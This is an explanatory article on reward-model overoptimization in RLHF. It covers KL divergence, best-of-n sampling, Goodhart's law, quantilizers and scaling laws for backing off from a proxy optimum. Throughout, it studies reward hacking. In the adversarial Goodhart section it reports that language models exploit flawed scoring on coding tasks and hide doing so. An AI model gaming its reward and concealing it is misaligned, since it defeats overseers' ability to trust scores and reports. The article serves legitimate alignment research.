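# Backing off from the optimum as protection against a flawed objective

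## What does it mean to back off from an optimum?

An AI system usually learns by optimization, in which a training procedure searches for the behavior that scores highest on some measure. Designers usually want something that no formula can compute, such as helpful answers or accurate summaries, so they substitute a measure that a computer can score. Optimizing the substitute often improves the real result for a while and then makes it worse. Several methods therefore keep the flawed measure but optimize it less than fully. The argument for them is that backing off slightly from the optimum gives up little and removes much of the harm. Whether that is right depends first on which optimum we mean.

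### A model that writes summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Their *true objective* was summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that convey a post faithfully to someone who will never read it. Only people can judge how well a summary does this, and their judgment is slow and expensive. The team therefore hired people to make about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which of two summaries a person would pick. Given a post and a summary, the reward model returns a number. This number is the *proxy*, the measurable objective that training optimizes in place of the true one.

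The model that writes the summaries follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible summary of a given post. Training started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, whose policy is called the *reference policy*. The team then used reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The full procedure, from human comparisons to adjusted policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

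It worked well. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. Optimizing less risks losing gains of this size.

The reward model still had odd gaps. When the researchers added the pointless question "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of embarrassing anecdotes, the smaller of their two main reward models gave the altered version a higher score about two-thirds of the time. The human comparisons used to train it were also imperfect. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The labelers' judgment is therefore itself only a stand-in for quality. Most experiments ignore this and treat either human preference or a large "gold" reward model as the truth.

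### Optimization pressure and KL divergence

*Optimization pressure* is how hard training pushes on the proxy. One can count training steps, but the usual yardstick is how far the policy has moved from where it started, in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

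where the sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In the simplest case, a reference policy has only two possible outputs, a good summary and a bad one, each with probability one half. A new policy that gives the good summary three times in four has a divergence of 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. A policy that always gives the good one has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for these two outputs. The divergence can be much larger when the new policy favors outputs that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of summary once in a thousand tries, a policy that produces only that kind has a divergence of at least log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. This is a large part of the measure's appeal, because the reward model learned from summaries written by people and ordinary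 models, and its scores are least reliable on text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

The easiest way to apply pressure involves no further training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the reference policy writes n summaries and one keeps whichever the proxy scores highest. The standard value for the resulting divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1000. The derivation is short. Rank everything the reference policy might write by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that scores lower than a given summary. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected summaries gives the formula.

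The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers state it as an exact equality. In the two-summary example, best-of-2 yields the good summary three times in four, so the true divergence is the 0.13 nats above, while the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true value in this example never passes 0.69. The formula is close to the true value when no single output is likely to appear twice among the n draws, as is usual with long texts and moderate n.

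Best-of-n is a gentle optimizer because its KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Reinforcement learning goes much further because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Stiennon and colleagues pushed one policy to about 250 nats, which by the formula would take best-of-n about 10<sup>109</sup> draws.

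KL divergence, measured in nats, is a good scale only within a single method, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence.

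### Goodhart's law and the usual curve

The 250-nat policy summarized a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics this way: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summary continues with a run of question marks, a complaint about negative effects, and a plea for help. The other samples that Stiennon and colleagues print follow nearly the same template, whatever the post was about. The reward model rated this kind of text highly, but labelers did not. When the policy was optimized furthest, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

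Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities start to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter for the shape of the curve. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the true value plus noise, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for luck. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a better team than a random draft would give, but not as good a team as the coach would expect from their heights. This kind of noise need not do damage. Gao and colleagues show that if true values and independent noise both follow normal distributions, the true value keeps rising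 with the proxy, only more slowly, so a curve that turns downward needs some other cause. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves the system out of the range where the proxy and the true objective were correlated and into one where they have little relation. The gymnastics summary looks like an example of this.

The usual graph plots the proxy score and true performance against optimization pressure. The proxy score rises throughout. True performance rises with it at first, though more slowly, then levels off and falls. The falling stretch is called *overoptimization*. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, in an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may also score very well on new posts, but it has become good at the wrong task.

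### Three points that are easy to confuse

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose the reference policy writes four kinds of summary. Mediocre ones make up 59% of its output and have a true value of 4. Terse, excellent ones make up 1% and are worth 10. Good but wordy ones make up 39.9% and are worth 7. The remaining 0.1% is gibberish, worth nothing. The reward model gives too much credit for length and has never seen gibberish, and it scores the four kinds 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

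| Draws (n) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 1.81 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 6.63 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 6.92 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 6.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.63 | 2.57 |
| no limit | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The *proxy optimum* is the policy with the highest proxy score. Here it writes gibberish every time.

The *true peak* is the amount of pressure at which true performance is highest along the path the optimizer takes. Here it is at n = 10, with a true value of 6.92. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) formalize the same idea in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They maximize the proxy subject to a divergence of at most K, plot the true reward against K, and define K* as the value of K beyond which the true reward declines.

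The *best policy for the true objective* always writes the terse summary and earns 10. No value of n comes near it, because best-of-n keeps a terse summary only when all the other draws were mediocre or terse. Backing off will not find this policy either. Finding it takes a better reward model, or at least a different optimization method, since the highest true score reached depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that reinforcement learning reached a higher true score at its peak than best-of-n did against the same kind of proxy.

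### Two ways to back off

Cutting back from best-of-1000 to best-of-10 lowers the proxy score by 0.63 points but raises the true value, which is what the designers want, by more than 4 points. The result moves from near the proxy optimum toward the true peak. It is hard to know where to stop, because outside an experiment nobody sees the true values in the right-hand column of the table.

If the table is right, someone who stops at n = 4 loses about 0.3 points of true value compared with n = 10. That loss is the *under-optimization cost*, accepted in exchange for protection against the table being wrong. Suppose gibberish actually makes up 3% of the reference policy's output, at the expense of the good but wordy summaries. Then best-of-10 has a true value of 5.15, best-of-4 has 5.86, and the true peak moves to n = 4. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how likely such errors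 are, how much they reduce true value, and how flat the true curve is just below its peak.

Evidence for one kind of retreat does not carry over to the other. If a badly overoptimized policy improves when its designers optimize it less, that shows they had gone past the peak, but not how much they would lose by stopping before it. A drop in proxy score does not measure the loss from under-optimization either. In the table, going from 1,000 draws back to 10 lowers the proxy by 0.63 but more than doubles the true value.

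### Where the methods come from

Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956 to describe stopping a search at the first option that meets a threshold for being acceptable. A threshold alone is weak protection against a bad proxy, because a cutoff of 3 in the example admits both the wordy summaries and the gibberish.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents it as a way to make satisficing precise. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer built on the example's reference policy writes gibberish 1% of the time, ten times the original rate. At this q, its expected harm can be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

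*Mild optimization* is the wider research problem of designing an agent that pursues its goal only to a limited degree and does not look for ways around the limit. MIRI researchers named the problem in 2016.

*KL penalties* and *early stopping* come from model training. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a term, weighted by beta, for divergence from the reference policy. Early stopping ends training while the proxy score is still rising. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a KL penalty to keep a language model from moving too far from its starting point, and according to Lambert's *Regularization*, most RLHF implementations still include one as of 2026.

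These methods tend to back off in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at a range of penalty weights and had people judge the results, which is a way to look for the true peak. Taylor's quantilizer is meant for an agent whose mistakes could do too much harm to be found by trial, so its restraint has to serve as insurance.

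## Why can a small step back gain more than it loses?

Near the top of a smooth curve, a small step back loses very little, because the slope there is close to zero. The same step avoids a large share of a proxy's errors, because they are concentrated among the options it scores highest. This second advantage applies only to some kinds of error.

### The arithmetic of a small retreat

Suppose an app controls one quantity, x, which sets how often it sends reminders. The proxy counts clicks, and nobody records how much the reminders annoy people. Let the proxy be $1-(x-1)^2$ and the unmeasured harm be $0.1x^4$, so the true objective is the proxy minus the harm. The proxy peaks at x = 1, where its slope is zero but the harm is still rising with a slope of 0.4. A step back of size δ from this peak therefore lowers the proxy by δ² and the harm by roughly 0.4δ. When δ is small, δ² is much smaller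 than 0.4δ, so the true objective rises.

| Step back from x = 1 | Proxy score lost | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0185 | 0.0160 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0344 | 0.0244 |
| 0.13 | 0.0169 | 0.0427 | 0.0258 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0590 | 0.0190 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0760 | −0.0140 |

A step back of 0.01 avoids 39 times as much harm as it loses in proxy score. At 0.1, the ratio falls to 3.4. The true peak is near x = 0.87, so the best step is about 0.13. A step of more than about 0.27 is worse than no step.

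For any smooth proxy P and harm H, the best step is approximately

$$\delta^* \approx \frac{H'}{|P''| + H''},$$

with the derivatives taken at the proxy's peak. Here that gives 0.4/(2 + 1.2), or 0.125. The formula contains the slope of the harm but not its level. A harm of 0.1 that stayed the same at every x would be just as bad at x = 1 and would give no reason to move. The formula also shows how little the calculus promises. If the proxy had a much sharper peak, say $1-50(x-1)^2$, the best step would be about 0.004 and the gain about 0.0008. Some retreat would still help, but hardly enough to bother with.

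George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the same mathematics in 1985 to explain how changes in the money supply can affect a whole economy. A firm that has set its best price loses very little profit if it fails to adjust that price after a small monetary shock. The loss is second-order, meaning proportional to the square of the firm's error. Akerlof and Yellen called this failure to adjust near-rational. But when many firms fail to adjust, output and employment change by a first-order amount, in proportion to the shock.

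In their model, a trivial private lapse does real damage elsewhere, whereas backing off from a proxy relies on a trivial sacrifice doing real good elsewhere. The calculus determines the relative size of the two effects, but not whether the effect elsewhere is good or bad. If reminders had an unmeasured benefit of $0.1x^4$ instead of a harm, a step back of 0.1 would lose 0.01 on the proxy and 0.034 of the unmeasured benefit. The app should then send more reminders than the number that maximizes the proxy.

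This example also differs from ordinary practice, because designers who use best-of-n or reinforcement learning on a language model usually stop long before the proxy optimum, while the proxy score is still climbing. A small step back from there lowers the proxy score by a first-order amount. Since the true objective equals the proxy minus the proxy's error, the step back raises it only if the error was growing faster than the score. At x = 1 the score had stopped growing, so any growth in the error was enough.

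### Noise disappoints but does no damage

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. This happens because the chosen option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

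*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. The proof compares the winner, meaning the option with the highest estimate, to the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the winner.

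The disappointment can be large. If every option is worth exactly zero and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is entirely error. It averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler also tried three options whose true values were evenly spaced. At a spacing of 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. (The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* attributes to an error in their simulation.) At a spacing of 3, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the overestimate is 0.07. So the curse is worst when the options are equally good, which is also when it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

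Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker blends each estimate with a prior expectation and picks the option with the highest blended value, which removes the systematic disappointment. Ben-Haim worries about where the probability distributions for the blending would come from. In the simplest case, where every option has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, blending pulls all the estimates toward the same average without changing their order, so the decision maker picks the same option as before but expects less of it.

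The same thing happens with a proxy. Let the true value V follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $\sigma_V^2$, and let the proxy score be U = V + X, where the noise X is independent of V and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_X^2$. Then

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,(u-\mu).$$

The fraction is always positive, so the true value keeps rising with the proxy score under noise of this kind. Suppose μ = 0 and the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true value, which makes the fraction one fifth. The best of ten draws then has an average proxy score of 3.44 and an average true value of 0.69. The best of a thousand has an average proxy score of 7.25 and an average true value of 1.45. The overestimate more than doubles, from 2.75 to 5.80, but a designer who stopped at ten draws for fear of noise would give up about half of the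 true value that a thousand would have brought, so the only reason to stop is the effort of making more draws.

### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from the goal

Something other than ordinary noise must therefore make true performance fall. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) examines the four mechanisms behind the law in more detail. It treats the regressional kind, the noise just described, as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

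Extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves outside the range where the proxy was reliable, has two sources. Sometimes the designers fitted too crude a model. Someone who had only watched the reminder app at x below 0.5 would have seen at most 0.006 of harm and could reasonably have ignored it, but the harm at x = 1 is sixteen times as large. In other cases, the relationship between the proxy and its target changes at some point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so measured wind relates differently to storm damage above that limit.

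Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A crude example is a teacher who changes grades, which does nothing for learning. Gao and colleagues give a subtler example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in experiments, with some effort wasted and quality rising less than the score.

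Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent games the measure to serve its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, cites evidence that language models now exploit flawed scoring on coding and problem-solving tasks and hide that they are doing so.

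The extremal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law can be reasons to back off, because they can make the result worse even as the score rises, while the regressional form is a reason to expect less from optimization.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do damage even when it measures without error everything it covers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features. People want more of each feature, but every increase uses up some of a limited resource, and the proxy counts only some of the features. They prove that if optimization settles at the proxy optimum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a counted feature, and raise the proxy score, so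 the state would not yet be the proxy optimum.

Neth works through a case with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and the budget requires $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing it spends everything on happiness and leaves beauty at zero. Moving back along the edge of the budget from that point gives these values:

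| Happiness (proxy score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Giving up 6% of the proxy score, from 4.25 to 4.00, raises the true value by 41%. Moving on to the last row gives up another 0.26 of proxy score and adds only 0.06 of true value. Supporters of backing off expect this pattern, and it appears here even though the proxy's peak is not smooth. The proxy optimum lies in a corner, where the budget limit meets the floor on beauty, so leaving it causes a first-order loss. That loss is very small, starting at about a nineteenth of a unit of happiness for each added unit of beauty.

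Whether optimizing the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Full optimization lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25 for a society that starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for one that starts with 2 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which the outcome can become arbitrarily bad, provided that some omitted feature can sink low enough. Neth objects that features often have a floor, as beauty does here, so the guarantee may never apply. The condition also excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. Neth instead supposes that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Then fully optimizing the proxy must leave things worse than they were at the start. The assumption seems reasonable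 for many things people care about, but the result covers only the end of the process, not how long the true value might rise beforehand.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (an online essay on error distributions) objected that, because every increase in a feature uses up part of the model's budget, the model rules out improvements that help several features at once. Such improvements are common, and where they exist, optimizing for one feature can improve the others for some time before the trade-offs begin.

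### Errors with heavy tails

Pure noise can make true performance fall if extreme errors are common enough. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, keep the assumption that the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, but drop the assumption that both are normal. The outcome then depends on the tail of each distribution, or how quickly its probability falls at high values.

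Suppose an option scores 6 on the proxy, where typical scores are near zero. The score might be 3 of true value and 3 of error, or 6 of one and none of the other. Under normal distributions, the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the value. It falls by 9 + 9 = 18 units for two threes and by 36 for a six, so a high score usually combines true value and error. If the logarithm falls with the square root instead, it falls by 1.73 + 1.73 = 3.46 units for two threes and by only 2.45 for a six. A high score then comes almost entirely from one source, and the higher the score, the more likely that source is the one with the heavier tail.

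Thomas and Kwa proved that if the error's tail is heavier than exponential, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's tail, then the average true value among options scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because all the selection goes into finding bigger errors. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the average true value keeps growing as long as the true value has no upper limit. In their worked example of the heavy-tailed case, a little selection raises the true value, and further selection gradually erases the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) report a similar split in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Normal errors produce only a very weak effect, but when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores go with lower true values.

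Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic, but a reader objected that returning to the average only puts people back where they started. Thomas and Kwa replied that independent errors cannot do worse than that, and that a laboratory would have a serious problem if its alignment training left its model no better than before. Their theory therefore does not explain losses that go below the starting point, which require an error that depends on the true value. In the summary-writing example with the four kinds of summary, unlimited best-of-n lowered the true value from 5.25 to zero because gibberish was worthless but got the highest score from the reward model.

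Dependence between the goal and the error is hard to treat in general. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that when both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect but can still shrink the benefit drastically. An example from the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's essay starts with normally distributed true values with standard deviation 1 and normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2. It then removes the error for every option whose true value is more than 1 away from zero. This makes the proxy more accurate, but the highest scores now go almost entirely to options with a true value of at most 1 and a large error. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value therefore levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit.

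*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the theory to training with a KL penalty, which heavy-tailed errors can also defeat. It also tested open-source reward models, using a search method developed for adversarial attacks, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. If that holds more widely, heavy-tailed noise probably doesn't bend the curves in language-model experiments, and a better explanation is that the outputs leave the range where the reward model was accurate.

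### When there is exactly one turning point

The usual graph shows true performance with a single peak, and it is not obvious that it should. It could rise and fall several times. For best-of-n the answer comes from a short calculation. Let u again be an output's place in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at that place. The true performance of best-of-n is

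$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

If r is smooth, integrating by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives

$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^{n}\,(-\log u)\,du.$$

The slope of true performance is thus a weighted sum of the slopes of r, with weights that are never negative. Raising n moves weight toward the top of the ranking. If r rises up to some point in the ranking and falls beyond it, the falling part gains weight relative to the rising part, so once true performance starts to fall, it cannot rise again as n grows.

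*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theorem that, as optimization pressure increases, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The two main conditions are that more pressure must raise the probability of a higher-scoring output relative to a lower-scoring one, and that the rate at which pressure changes the logarithm of an output's probability must increase with its proxy score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. So does the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its proxy score.

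Khalaf and colleagues state this for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Let the true reward be 1 for outputs in the bottom tenth of the proxy's ranking and for those between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Its average under best-of-n is 0.20 for one draw and 0.18 for two. It then climbs to 0.27 at six draws and falls after that, so it turns twice. For best-of-n the conclusion is safe if the true reward itself turns at most once as one moves up the proxy's ranking. The four cases are then:

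| Khalaf and colleagues' name | True reward, moving up the proxy's ranking | True performance as pressure increases |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Falls throughout |

In the two middle cases, it matters where the true reward turns. If it starts falling at a point low in the ranking, best-of-n may decline from the second draw onward, because a single draw already often lands above the good region.

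In reward hacking, true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized harder. To produce this pattern deliberately, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with a small language model. They set the proxy equal to the true reward for most responses, but among those the proxy scored highest, they made true reward fall as the proxy score rose. True reward increased with the number of draws and then decreased. Errors confined to the top of the ranking are therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish how often real reward models have such errors.

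Reward grokking is a difficult case for anyone who favors restraint. For example, a reward model might rank plain answers, worth 5, in the bottom half, padded answers, worth 3, in the next 45%, and thorough answers, worth 9, in the top 5%. A single draw has an average true value of 4.30. Choosing the answer the model ranks highest gives an average of 4.09 with two draws, 4.11 with three, 5.41 with ten and 8.54 with fifty. A cautious designer who tried two draws, saw the result get worse and went back to one would miss nearly all of the available improvement.

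Because there is only one turning point, the best amount of optimization pressure is much easier to find, and Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method relies on this. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily move probability up the ranking in such an orderly way, so the declines it produces need a separate, geometric explanation.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the reminder example, a small step back lost little proxy score because the peak was smooth. With a pointed peak, such as $1-|x-1|$, a step back of 0.1 loses 0.1 of proxy score and avoids only 0.034 of harm, and smaller steps also lose more than they gain. Stepping back from a pointed peak can still be worthwhile, as the example of happiness and beauty showed, but the designer has to know how the slopes of the proxy score and the harm compare. At a smooth peak, it was enough to know that the harm was rising.

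A step back from the optimum also has to move toward behavior that is known to be safer. Setting x to 1.1 loses exactly as much proxy score as setting it to 0.9, but it adds 0.046 of harm, while 0.9 avoids 0.034. An app that chose between the two by coin toss would lose 0.01 of proxy score and cause slightly more harm on average than if it had stayed at 1. Optimizing carelessly therefore does not give the same protection as backing off. Quantilizers and KL penalties both start from a trusted reference policy because they need a safer direction to move in, and how well they protect depends on how safe that policy is.

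The last assumption is that the errors grow fast enough as pressure increases. It doesn't hold for normally distributed noise, because the true value keeps rising along with the error. With the padded answers, the proxy is misleading in the middle of its ranking but accurate at the top, so more pressure eventually fixes the problem. The proxy score rises in all four of Khalaf and colleagues' cases, so a designer can't tell which case applies without some measurement of the true objective.

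## How is the cost of under-optimizing measured?

Measuring the performance lost by under-optimizing requires scoring the true objective independently at many levels of optimization pressure. These must include levels well past the peak, because a peak is recognizable only once performance has clearly fallen. A training log is not enough, because it records only the proxy score.

Human ratings are the obvious way to measure the quality lost by under-optimizing, but they are expensive, and detecting small differences takes many of them. Suppose people prefer one policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and another policy's 59% of the time. Each policy needs about 4,800 comparisons for that gap to reach two standard errors, so a sweep of ten settings needs about 48,000, roughly three-quarters as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected to train their reward models. Human ratings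 also arrive too slowly to follow a training run. For both reasons, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of people to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human raters by using a model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model is cheap enough to run on every answer at every level of optimization pressure.

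Gao and colleagues had the reference policy write pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. The reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty, except in one separate test of such penalties. They shifted all scores to give the reference policy an average of zero, so the gold score directly measures the gain from optimization.

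As in real RLHF, the proxy learns from a limited number of comparisons and cannot fully reproduce their source. The design does not model any mismatch between the comparisons and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission its main limitation.

For best-of-n, they reused one large pool of answers to each prompt instead of drawing new answers at every n. From this pool, one can calculate the probability that each answer would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n. With three answers in the pool and n = 2, the top-ranked answer has the highest score in two of the three possible subsets, and the middle one has it in the third. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and summing them gives the expected gold score at that n, with much less noise than repeated sampling.

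### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the true score improves at the start and β is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

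Setting the slope to zero locates the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | about 7.4 times the peak's |

In Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, the constants α and β determine the whole curve, including how flat it is near the top. The caption to their chart of maximum best-of-n scores gives α/2β, but under their law α/2β is the peak's position, not its height.

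They chose the formulas by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. After settling on the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. That was 60 times as many draws, but it increased d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning law can't be right for very light optimization, where a very cautious designer would work, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. A version without this flaw extrapolated worse.

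Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

### What moves the peak

Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew. By the formula in the table, a smaller β moves the peak to a higher KL. A KL budget set at the peak for a small proxy is therefore too small for a large one, and a team that improves its reward model without changing its budget loses more and more by under-optimizing.

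More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the constants did not follow a clean law. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help much. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Aouad and colleagues have since fitted a law that links the amount of data to the KL budget it can support.

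The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

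### Curves from people and independent judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already used human ratings in 2020 to measure the effect of optimizing summaries against an early version of their reward model, with a range of KL penalty weights. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. In a separate experiment, they ran best-of-n against the reward models and against ROUGE, a standard metric that counts overlapping words. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE, so human ratings also suggest that a worse proxy brings an earlier and lower peak.

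No human-rated sweep that continues past the peak seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is the work of Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, which covers the first short stretch of the curve. They used texts that several people had already rated and shifted weight toward those with high proxy scores, without training a model. They proved that when the weights grow exponentially with the proxy score, as in the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the gain close to the reference policy is approximately

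$$A\sqrt{K} + BK,$$

where K is the KL divergence. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. Since K = d², this has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law. The shape is thus close to a mathematical necessity under very light optimization, and what Gao and colleagues added is evidence that it holds much further out.

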